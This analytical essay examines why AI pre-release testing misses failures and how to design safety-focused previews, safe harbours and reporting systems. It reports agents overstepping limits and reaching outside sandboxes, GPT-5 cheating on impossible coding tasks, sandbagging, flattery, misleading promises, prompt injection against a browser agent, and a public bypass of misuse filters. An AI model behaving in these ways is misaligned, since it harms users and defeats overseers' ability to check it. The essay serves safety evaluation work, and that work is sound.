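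| Attacks through a browser (Claude in Chrome) | 123 test cases of prompt injection | Anthropic's testers for injections, outside researchers for flaws in the extension | The tests covered the model but not the extension |
| Reckless acts in long tasks (Claude Mythos Preview) | About a dozen checks in 24 hours | Anthropic's staff, in internal use | The tests had too few long tasks, and the acts were rare |
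| A new quirk, calculator hacking (GPT-5.1) | Kinds of misbehaviour already known | OpenAI, after release | Nobody had a test for it |

The first evidence of the failure came from a limited preview for GPT-3 and, if the trial in India counts as a limited preview, for Bing. For Mythos Preview, it came from internal use. In the other three cases, it came from the developer's testers, outside researchers or use after general release.

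Most of these failures had more than one cause. The causes fall into five groups, and better pre-release evaluation would help with some much more than others.

### Nobody looked

GPT-3's spam, Bing's long personal chats and GPT-4o's flattery all fell outside what their developers had chosen to test. One remedy is to let more kinds of people choose what to test. *Reality Check* (2025) describes red-teaming challenges for members of the public, who needn't be skilled attackers. They may try "off-label" uses that experts wouldn't think of, or find failures in other languages and cultures that experts wouldn't think to look for. A developer can also write a test for each of its published rules on model behaviour, and run open-ended audits of replayed conversations.

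Testers also need time. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) reviewed six red-teaming exercises and found that some testers with a time limit kept returning to harms that were easy to provoke. Crowdsourced testers spent about 30 to 50 minutes on each task, while two of the exercises reportedly involved six or seven months of red teaming before release. None of the six gave a large, varied group both plenty of time and a free choice of subject. An exercise that did would be close to a limited preview, except that the testers would still be trying to break the system.

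Developers can also collect plenty of data and still measure the wrong thing. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) cites a study by Pandey of seven ways working agents fail. In that study, no standard metric detected more than two of them. In one case, accuracy stayed between 86% and 88% while the variety of the system's outputs fell to less than a sixth of what it had been.

Even a much broader search before release would miss some failures. Testing a use in the lab doesn't show how many customers will want it, and misjudging that demand was OpenAI's main error with GPT-3. A new product will also have uses that nobody on the test team can imagine.

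### The test was unlike real use

Some failures appear only when several conditions occur together. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) audited 102 evaluations of agents published between January 2025 and September 2026. In one evaluation, the violation rate reached 85% when models had tools and was zero when they could only write text. In another, *The Missing Boundary*, agents overstepped their authority in 55% of runs when the limits in their instructions had degraded and a forbidden action was also possible. With only one of these conditions, or neither, the rate was at most 9.33%. A test that changed only one condition would have made the agents look much safer.

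Anthropic found that Mythos Preview tried to get around restrictions most often when it lacked access that its task needed, or when an outage or a bug stopped its work. A tidy test environment may include neither problem, but testers can create both by running the model with real tools on isolated computers. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of 487 public reports about agents, also calls for tests that vary an agent's workload and permissions and make it recover from faults, with no attacker involved.

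An agent also needs a way to stop. In one benchmark that Bouke cites, GPT-5 cheated on 54% of a set of impossible coding tasks, but on only 9% when it could refer the task to a person. In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abandon an evaluation task, but a configuration error kept the command from working, and the model tried seven more times. Only 26 of the 102 evaluations scored a safe stop as a separate outcome, so most could not fully separate sensible stops from failures.

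More realistic tests would probably have revealed more of Mythos Preview's recklessness. But nobody can test every combination of tools, permissions and faults, and the model may recognise that an elaborate simulation is a test.

### The failure was too rare

Aiming tests at the conditions that provoke a rare failure is usually far more efficient than running more tests. Bouke calculates from OpenAI's figures that, in the Hugging Face incident, tasks no OpenAI model had ever solved were about 47 times as likely as other tasks to come up in the agents' discussions. A few hundred impossible tasks could therefore reveal more about this behaviour than thousands of solvable ones.

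Testers can target a failure only if somebody knows or guesses what triggers it. When a failure is rare and has no known trigger, users will probably encounter it before testers do. A small preview may also miss it, so the developer has to keep monitoring after general release.

### The failure was too slow

*The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) argues that some harms, including emotional dependence on a chatbot and the loss of skills, build up over months, so fixed scoring rules applied before release can't detect them even in principle.

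Tests that score one reply at a time miss harm that develops over long use, but a developer can also look for early signs of it. OpenAI now tests whether replies encourage emotional reliance, which may appear well before any lasting harm. It could also pay volunteers to use an unreleased model for a month and interview them during and after that period, much as it did in its earlier study with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

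A month-long study of volunteers would miss failures that take longer than a month to appear, as would a preview of the same length. Longer studies may not finish in time to be useful, since OpenAI replaced GPT-5 several times within a year. Volunteers who know that researchers are watching may also behave differently from people who use a chatbot in private.

### Someone discounted a warning

Extra testing does little good if the developer doesn't act on a warning it already has, as happened with GPT-4o. All six exercises that Feffer and colleagues reviewed found problematic behaviour, but none led the developer to withhold the model. Feffer and colleagues suggest that internal teams have a conflict of interest and will probably never recommend blocking a release, while outside teams often lack the power to block one. The releases may still have been reasonable, because developers proposed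 or made fixes, but the published accounts often gave too little detail to tell whether those fixes had worked.

A developer can decide before testing begins which results would delay a launch and who has the authority to delay it. Someone also has to read the results promptly. Bouke describes an OpenAI agent that reached an Australian government statistics portal during an evaluation on June 18, 2026. OpenAI did not detect this until August 11.

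If a few testers could stop any launch by saying that the model felt slightly off, they would sometimes raise false alarms, and managers would soon look for ways around them.

### What only testing should find

Developers should find some failures before any user has access, because the first case among users could be the disaster they wanted to prevent. These failures include a model's ability to help make biological or chemical weapons or to break into important computer systems, and other misuse that is very rare but could kill many people.

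A limited preview is a poor way to find failures that only rare malicious users would trigger. Suppose one user in a million would try to make a dangerous pathogen. A preview with 1,000 users has about a 0.1% chance of including such a person, while a product with 100 million users would have about 100 of them. Anyone who got useful help would also have no reason to report it.

Testers can check whether a model has a dangerous ability without causing the harm. Experts can judge whether instructions for a weapon would work without anyone building it, and a model can attack a simulated network, as Mythos Preview did. Mowshowitz argues in *Claude Mythos* that selling access to that model to anyone with a credit card would have revealed unknown flaws in essentially all the world's software to attackers.

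A test that finds nothing is weak evidence that a rare danger is absent. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) compares a model that gives a harmful answer to 1 prompt in 1,000 with one that does so half as often. On a test of 520 prompts, the more dangerous model has a 59% chance of giving no harmful answers and the safer one has a 77% chance, so finding none barely distinguishes them.

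A modest test can be informative about common harms. If one model gives harmful answers to 1 prompt in 100 and another to 1 in 200, a clean result is about 14 times as likely from the safer model. Rarer harms require many more prompts. If the safer model still fails half as often, and the more dangerous one fails less than about once in 70,000 prompts, even a clean result on 100,000 prompts can't double the odds that the tested model is the safer one.

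Kaur argues that tests that separate dangerous models from safe ones are worth more than longer tests. Suppose a skilled red-team campaign would succeed against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. One unsuccessful campaign would then be as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 clean prompts in the 1-in-1,000 comparison. These rates are invented, and estimating real ones would require running the campaign on models already known to be dangerous or safe.

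*International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns of "sandbagging", in which a model performs worse in an evaluation than it does elsewhere, so a dangerous ability could stay hidden. Such tests can also cause harm. Of the 22 agent incidents that Bouke reviewed, 19 involved an open route to the internet from an environment that was supposed to be isolated.

Developers can also bring more outsiders into the search. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that a week-long public test of its misuse filters in February 2025 produced a general bypass. Over 3,000 hours of earlier paid testing had not produced one, although the public faced a different version of the filters and had an automatic grader to guide them. The difference between what red teams and wider groups find therefore depends partly on how many people are looking and how varied they are.

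### How developers define and report red teaming

Feffer and colleagues also surveyed 104 research papers and found no agreement on what red teaming is, who should do it or what an attacker can be assumed to know. The exercises varied widely in their resources and aims. Some had a narrow aim, such as finding risks to national security, while others looked for "harmful" behaviour in general.

Developers had no common standard for reporting the results. Only three of the six exercises led to published examples of harmful behaviour. One developer released all 38,961 of its testers' attacks, while others withheld details, saying they were too sensitive. No developer gave the full cost. The researchers relied on public accounts, so the companies may have done more than they disclosed.

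If a developer doesn't publish what its red team tried, outsiders can't tell whether the team looked for the failures it missed. Feffer and colleagues therefore want reports to list the important risks that testers knowingly left out. Anthropic came close to this when it explained what its 24-hour review of Mythos Preview had lacked, but it wrote that explanation after the failures had appeared.

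### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Researchers do not appear to have published an experiment comparing what a red team and a preview group found in the same version of a model. OpenAI's deployment simulation study compares two kinds of test with later use, but includes neither group. Other researchers have compared tests with incidents.

Kumar and colleagues compared their registry with InjecAgent, a benchmark of 1,054 prompt-injection cases, all of which involve an attacker. The registry includes 92 failures without an attacker, such as an agent deleting files it was supposed to leave alone, and 87 of these had real consequences for someone. InjecAgent also covers only three of the registry's 12 types of system.

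This comparison is with a single benchmark, which was designed to study injections and therefore leaves out failures without an attacker. The comparison does show what a developer would miss by relying on such a test alone.

Bouke's 22 incidents are weak evidence that testing finds nearly all reckless behaviour, even though twelve happened in evaluations, six in internal tests, three in training and only one in deployment. Bouke included only incidents with a first-hand report from a developer, evaluator or public body, and a customer's agent deleting the wrong folder seldom leads to one. In 20 of the 22 cases, the agent also had an effect outside its permitted limits, so testers often learned of the behaviour after that effect had occurred.

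### What the published cases leave out

Collections of incidents include only failures that somebody published. Kumar and colleagues note that companies with good disclosure programmes look worse than others, and that people seldom report safeguards that worked. Among the 336 records in which a generative AI agent acted, 24% involved real harm, but the share rose to 40% when the researchers removed the ten largest sources. The six cases here come from only three companies, all of which published unusually detailed accounts, so they can help explain why tests miss failures but can't show how often this happens.

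Successful red teaming is also harder to see. Suppose a model has 100 serious faults. Red teamers find 95, which the developer fixes quietly, and preview users find four of the other five. The public will hear only about the four found in the preview. *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals* (Weedon, 2025) asks OpenAI to publish which risks it chooses to fix and whether red-team findings lead to changes or only to documentation. Feffer and colleagues do offer some evidence in favour of red teaming, which in all six exercises revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed.

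Hindsight makes failures look easier to prevent than they were. *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract* (2026) examined 52 public incidents and judged that a working layer of safeguards around the model would have fully prevented 40 of them, but the researchers already knew what had gone wrong in each case. The same problem affects any claim that a tester could have found Bing's hostility in an afternoon.

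Evidence from before the outcome, such as the complaint from India and OpenAI staff's doubts about GPT-4o, is more reliable. Even these warnings are hard to judge without knowing how many equally worrying complaints were not followed by a problem, and neither Microsoft nor OpenAI has published that number.

The version testers examined may also differ from the one people used, as it did with Bing and Mythos Preview. Behaviour can change even after release. Williams and colleagues found that the typical rate of misbehaviour varied more while a single model was in use than from one model to the next, although OpenAI was also changing the models' standing instructions during this time. A test that found no problems may therefore have been correct about the version it covered.

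## How to design a preview that looks for safety problems

A developer that wants a preview to reveal safety problems has to decide beforehand what it wants to learn, whom to admit, what to record and which results would stop the release. If it opens the preview mainly to fix bugs and gauge interest, it will find safety problems only by luck. In *Best practices for deploying language models* (2022), OpenAI, Cohere and AI21 Labs recommended rate limits, approval of applications and monitoring for unusual activity. Those measures mostly restrict misuse, so a developer needs other methods to find failures that occur during well-meaning use.

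### Questions and written predictions

Developers should use a preview to answer a question that tests can't. For GPT-3, the question was what customers would want the model to do. For an agent, it might be whether people still check its work after a month. Developers should use tests instead to look for dangerous abilities, such as help with weapons.

Before admitting anyone to the preview, staff should write down numerical predictions of what will happen. When OpenAI's expert testers felt that the GPT-4o update was slightly off, they had no agreed threshold to weigh against good user ratings. A written prediction is harder to explain away than an impression. But it can also narrow people's attention to the failures it names, so some staff should read randomly chosen conversations without a checklist.

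### Who takes part

Early users differ from later ones even when anyone can sign up. In early 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's launch, about 80% of its weekly users had typically male names, according to Harvard Gazette (2025). OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* reports that the share with typically feminine names was 37% in January 2024 and 52% in July 2025. A 1,000-person preview would include about 200 women with the early 2023 mix and about 520 with the July 2025 mix.

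Age skews samples of conversations in a similar way. By July 2025, people aged 18 to 25 were sending nearly half of the messages from adults, so a reviewer who picks messages at random will see little of how a 70-year-old uses the product. Picking users first, then some of each user's messages, avoids this.

The enthusiasts on a waitlist usefully try unusual things, but they also forgive mistakes and know how to work around them. A developer can invite existing customers at random and pay them, with extra invitations for older people and speakers of languages missing from the waitlist. This costs money, and some of those customers will hardly use the product.

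Deciding when to admit vulnerable users is harder. In an automated analysis of 1.5 million Claude conversations, Sharma and colleagues found signs of severe vulnerability in about 1 in 300. If a developer keeps vulnerable users out of the preview, they will first use the product at general release. If it admits them on the first day, it puts the people with the most to lose at risk. A reasonable compromise is to start with simulated conversations that clinicians review, then admit vulnerable users once trained staff are available to help them.

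### How much use, and with which abilities

Adding users helps the developer find failures that affect only certain kinds of people, and running the preview for longer helps it find failures that develop slowly. The developer should also keep the model unchanged for part of the preview, or it won't know which version the evidence applies to. This means leaving minor faults unfixed for a few weeks. Serious faults need fixing right away, and the developer then has to start collecting evidence again for any behaviour the fix might have changed.

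The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu) lists staged access as an example of a safety measure. A developer can begin with vetted users and admit more as monitoring results come in. The developer can also stage abilities, for example by letting an agent only propose deletions for two weeks before allowing it to carry them out.

Limiting what an agent can do during a preview also hides failures. Anthropic kept the 1,000 users of its first Chrome pilot off financial sites, so it could learn little about attacks there. Recording what the agent tried to do before a person or a safeguard stopped it helps, because a blocked deletion is evidence of a failure even though it harms nobody. Before general release, at least some preview users also need to try the agent with all the abilities it will have afterwards.

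### Finding failures that users do not report

Users complain only about problems they notice, and they may rate a faulty response highly. A preview can instead ask narrower questions. In a pilot, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) had ordinary testers use chatbots to plan a meal, plan a trip or read about a television series without spoilers. Testers who planned a meal then rated whether the advice conflicted with their dietary restrictions and how likely they were to cook the meal. The second rating matters because a dangerous recipe can do harm only if someone follows it.

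Trained annotators judged the same kinds of conversation as the testers. In the example results for the meal planner, the testers' answers gave a risk score of 2.03 out of 10 and the annotators' labels gave 3.56. For one television chatbot, the testers' score was higher, at 5.00 compared with 3.58. The two scores combine different questions, so the gap doesn't measure how many failures the testers missed. But a developer using only one of these sources would have judged the risk differently depending on which one it was.

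OpenAI tried another approach in early 2026, searching for failures through users' reactions. Sheahan describes how AI judges picked out past ChatGPT conversations in which the user's mood worsened. Without being told which faults to expect, the judges then assessed whether ChatGPT had done something wrong that might explain the change, quoted their evidence and grouped similar cases. Conversations with worsening mood were about twice as likely to contain breaches of the behaviour rules in OpenAI's Model Spec.

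In one case, a user asked ChatGPT for an Excel macro to delete selected data. The request didn't specify whether to clear certain cells or remove whole rows. ChatGPT wrote code that removed whole rows, without asking or suggesting a backup. The user ran it and came back, surprised and annoyed, to report that all their data was gone. Someone reading only the code could easily have approved it. OpenAI's deployment simulation would probably have missed the problem too, because it ends each conversation before the user can respond.

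Other faults appeared only over several messages. In one conversation, ChatGPT promised to work on a task in the background, which it couldn't do, and the user waited for hours. In another, it ended eight replies in a row with the same offer of further help, though a single offer would have been harmless.

OpenAI checked the judges in two ways. The judges identified differences between models that the company already knew about, such as GPT-5's less colloquial tone, using only the conversations. Newer judges also did better than older ones on a separate set of examples labelled by human experts. That set contained more bad behaviour than ordinary traffic, so it doesn't show how many false alarms the method would raise in practice.

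Sheahan gives the ratio of two but not the rates behind it, which matter for a preview. Suppose that mood worsens in 5% of conversations, and that 4% of these contain a breach, compared with 2% of the rest. A reviewer who reads 1,000 conversations flagged for worsening mood will find about 40 breaches, compared with about 20 in 1,000 unflagged ones. But about 90% of all breaches will be in conversations that the search did not flag.

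Some kinds of failure will be flagged especially rarely. Flattery and wrong answers that people trust seldom upset anyone at first, and someone who gives up and closes the window leaves no reaction to study. Users can also be upset by the subject rather than the answer, and a judge that has read an angry reply may be too likely to fault the answer before it. The study also covered only users whose settings let OpenAI use their conversations to improve its models.

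A preview therefore needs random checks as well. If the product is an agent, staff can compare what it told the user with the record of what it did. They can also interview people who stopped using the product, who may have left because of a failure they never reported.

### Who reads reports, and who can stop the preview

Microsoft's trial in India drew a complaint about the problem that mattered, but the representative who answered it didn't know what it was about. A preview needs a named person on the safety staff who reads every serious report within a day and records what the company did about it. Most reports will be trivial, but that person has to spend time on them to catch the others.

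Software can stop some failures faster than people can. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) recommends canary releases, in which a developer raises exposure gradually and restores the previous version automatically if certain warning signs appear, such as alerts about leaked data or an unusual pattern of tool use. But automatic triggers work only for problems that someone has chosen to measure. GPT-4o's flattery raised its ratings, so a trigger based on ratings would have missed it. So someone also needs the authority to pause a preview on judgement alone.

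### Reports from outsiders

Outside researchers found the flaws in Claude's browser extension by examining software that anyone could install. Many AI companies' terms of service forbid such testing, or testing of the model's safeguards. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposed two protections for people who test AI systems in good faith. A company would promise not to sue researchers who follow its disclosure rules (a legal safe harbour) and would not suspend their accounts (a technical safe harbour).

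Companies had already suspended researchers without warning or a chance to appeal. Longpre and colleagues add that fear of such reprisals can push researchers towards milder subjects, such as harmless prompts. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter supporting the idea, according to Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*.

Criminals might call themselves researchers, so Longpre and colleagues suggested letting trusted universities or nonprofits decide whose accounts to protect. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes protecting testers only if they show that they followed set rules. It also points out that a developer can promise much of this by contract, without waiting for a law.

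Companies and regulators had adopted parts of these proposals by 2026. In January HackerOne (2026), which runs programmes that reward people for reporting flaws, published a standard safe harbour for its customers, the *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement*. A company that adopts it exempts good-faith research from conflicting terms of service and promises not to take legal action over that research. The promise covers only the company's own systems, so it wouldn't protect a tester whose agent accessed someone else's.

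In 2022 the US Justice Department said it would stop prosecuting good-faith security research, but HackerOne's chief legal officer said in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* that this policy doesn't necessarily cover all AI research.

In March, OpenAI (2026) opened a public programme that rewards reports of safety problems, including agents that attackers can hijack. A hijacking has to work at least half the time to qualify. This rule spares staff from investigating reports they can't reproduce, but a preview should also accept reports of rarer failures, because it is partly meant to find those that happen once in a thousand attempts. The programme also excludes jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards. OpenAI accepts reports of some jailbreaks through private programmes. For the one on biological risks,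 it selects the participants and has them sign non-disclosure agreements.

Anthropic excludes harmful model responses from its security programme and directs people to a separate email address to report them. For Fable 5, it also opened a HackerOne programme for jailbreaks related to hacking.

Companies that sign the EU Code go further by agreeing to give independent evaluators free access to their most capable models on the market and not to retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules. They normally can't delay publication of a finding by more than 30 business days. Signing is voluntary, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. This commitment may not help anyone testing a closed preview, because it concerns models already on the market.

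Even a protected researcher may not know where to send a report. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 reporting systems. Only three allowed anonymous reports, and the forms ranged from 7 fields to 53. Most collected too little about which version of a model the reporter had used and how they had accessed it. Companies also seldom passed reports on to competitors whose products might have the same flaw. In September 2026, for example, five browser products had the same flaw.

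FLARE-AI is a shared form with six required fields. It produces a report in a standard format, which the reporter can send to several developers, security agencies and incident databases at once. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other organisations helped to develop it, and some recipients have committed to connecting their systems. Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster fixes, but a company running a preview could still adopt the form now instead of inventing its own.

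### A worked example: an email agent

Suppose a company has built an agent that summarises email threads, drafts replies and, with permission, sends and deletes messages. Red teamers have already attacked it. The company wants to know what unreported harm the agent does in ordinary use, and whether people keep checking its work. All the figures in this plan are invented.

Staff begin with four predictions.

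| Prediction | How staff check it |
|---|---|
| At most 1 in 10,000 messages goes to the wrong person | Software flags unexpected recipients, and staff ask the user |
| At most 1 in 200 summaries omits an important change | Reviewers compare 2,000 random summaries with the emails |
| In week eight, users still open at least half of the emails behind summaries that mention a date | Usage logs |
| The agent obeys none of 300 planted instructions, and monitoring flags at least 285 | Staff send harmless test messages, such as one telling the agent to add a certain word to its next draft |

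The company admits three groups and reports their results separately. For the first, it invites customers at random until 600 accept, and pays them. With 600 people, it has about a 95% chance of including at least one of any kind of customer that makes up 1 in 200 of those willing to join. The second group is 200 volunteers from the waitlist, who will probably use the agent heavily and in odd ways. The third is 40 specialists, including security researchers and executive assistants, who work in test accounts with invented correspondents. They may attack the agent as they like, under a written safe harbour.

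The preview lasts eight weeks, because people need time to get used to the agent and stop checking its work. In the first two weeks the agent only writes drafts. From week three it can send or delete a message after the user approves. From week five users can approve routine replies in advance, as they will be able to after release.

Deleted emails stay recoverable for 30 days, and each outgoing message waits ten minutes so the user can cancel it. The agent can't open folders that the user has marked as medical, legal or financial. A line at the foot of each message tells the recipient that an AI agent helped write it and how to report a problem. The company logs every action the agent proposes, including blocked ones. It stores email text only for users who have separately agreed to this, and deletes it after 90 days.

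Under the stop rule, the safety officer on duty pauses the agent for everyone after one confirmed case in which it sends confidential information to a stranger, obeys a real attacker or destroys something unrecoverable. The officer doesn't need a manager's permission.

The agent will probably send a few messages to the wrong person, so the preview needs a threshold for these mistakes. If the agent sends five messages a day for each of the 800 customers and volunteers, it sends 20,000 in a working week, and the prediction allows for two mistakes. If it makes six or more in a week, it goes back to drafts only. If the true average is two a week, this threshold will be reached by chance in about 1.7% of weeks, which makes the chance of reaching it at least once in the six weeks of sending about one in ten. If the true average is eight, the chance in any given week is about 81%. These odds assume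 that the mistakes are independent and that the checks catch them all.

To leave the preview, the agent has to meet all four predictions in the last four weeks, and it has to meet the first three among the randomly invited users alone. Staff must have resolved every serious report, and the model and its permissions must not have changed during those weeks. Someone outside the product team signs the decision. The company then admits 10,000 users and keeps monitoring. If users have stopped opening their emails but the summaries are accurate, the company may go ahead anyway, but it must explain why in writing.

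The plan delays the launch by at least two months. The randomly invited users cost $120,000, at $200 each. Checking 2,000 summaries at five minutes each takes about 170 hours.

### Consent, privacy and who bears the risk

One objection to previews is that users take on risk for the developer's benefit. The usual reply is that without a preview, far more people would face the same risk at general release. That reply holds only if the developer has already run the tests that don't require users and compensates participants for what they lose.

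Participants also have to understand what they are agreeing to. Article 61 of the EU AI Act requires that people be told a real-world test's aims, its expected length and how to get the system's decisions reversed before they join. This applies to tests of certain high-risk systems, such as some of those used in border control. Participants can leave at any time without giving a reason or being disadvantaged. Article 60 also requires a national authority to approve a written test plan, although no reply within 30 days generally counts as approval.

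An amendment extending the real-world testing rules took effect on August 2, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing*. The rules usually wouldn't cover an ordinary email agent, but its developer could copy their consent requirements. NIST gets approval from its own research protection office before it enrols anyone in its field tests, while companies often ask users of commercial previews for little more than a click.

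People who write to a preview user have not agreed to take part in the preview. An email agent may read a friend's account of an illness, or send a client the wrong file. Asking every correspondent for consent is impractical, and a notice on outgoing mail comes too late for someone whose message the agent has already read. The developer can restrict the agent's access to sensitive folders, make actions reversible and give outsiders a way to complain. These steps reduce the harm but don't obtain consent, and the problem continues after general release.

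A company can also use the word "preview" to excuse launching too early. Microsoft's Bing preview had a million testers, and Anthropic called its Chrome extension a beta for about eight months after opening it to all paying subscribers. A limit on the number of users, an end date and a published rule for when to stop the preview make that excuse harder to use. The EU rules cap a real-world test at six months, which can be extended once by up to six more. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 60* also includes a duty to protect participants who are vulnerable because of age or disability.

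Privacy limits how closely anyone can look for quiet failures. An email agent's logs contain other people's emails, and *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* warns that logs can leak sensitive details unless developers remove them and control access to the logs. Sharma and colleagues used Clio, a tool that summarises groups of similar conversations so that researchers don't have to read individual ones. But privacy rules restricted their analysis to single conversations, so they couldn't track whether a person became more dependent from week to week.

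In a preview, the developer can ask participants to let staff link and read their conversations. This has to be a separate request, because the European Commission's *Recital 141* distinguishes consent to take part in a test from consent to the processing of personal data. People who agree may be less concerned about privacy than other users, or more careful about what they type.

### The comparison with drug trials

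AI developers could borrow several practices from drug testing. Drug companies also widen exposure in stages, typically giving a new drug to a few dozen people, then a few hundred patients, then hundreds or thousands. After approval, regulators keep collecting reports of side effects, because even the largest trials are too small to reveal the rarest ones. Trial staff write down in advance what they will measure and when they will stop, and in many large trials an independent committee reviews the results as they come in.

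The comparison with drug trials fails in other ways. A drug's formula normally stays the same through its later trials, while a developer may change a model every week. Trial doctors set the dose and often compare patients with a control group, whereas preview users decide how much to use a product and what for. A drug mostly affects the person who takes it, but an email agent can harm anyone in the address book. Strangers may also find wording that makes a safe model behave dangerously, a risk that drugs don't have. And a drug company generally needs a regulator's approval before it can sell its product, while the developer of an email agent usually writes its own exit rule and decides whether it has met it.
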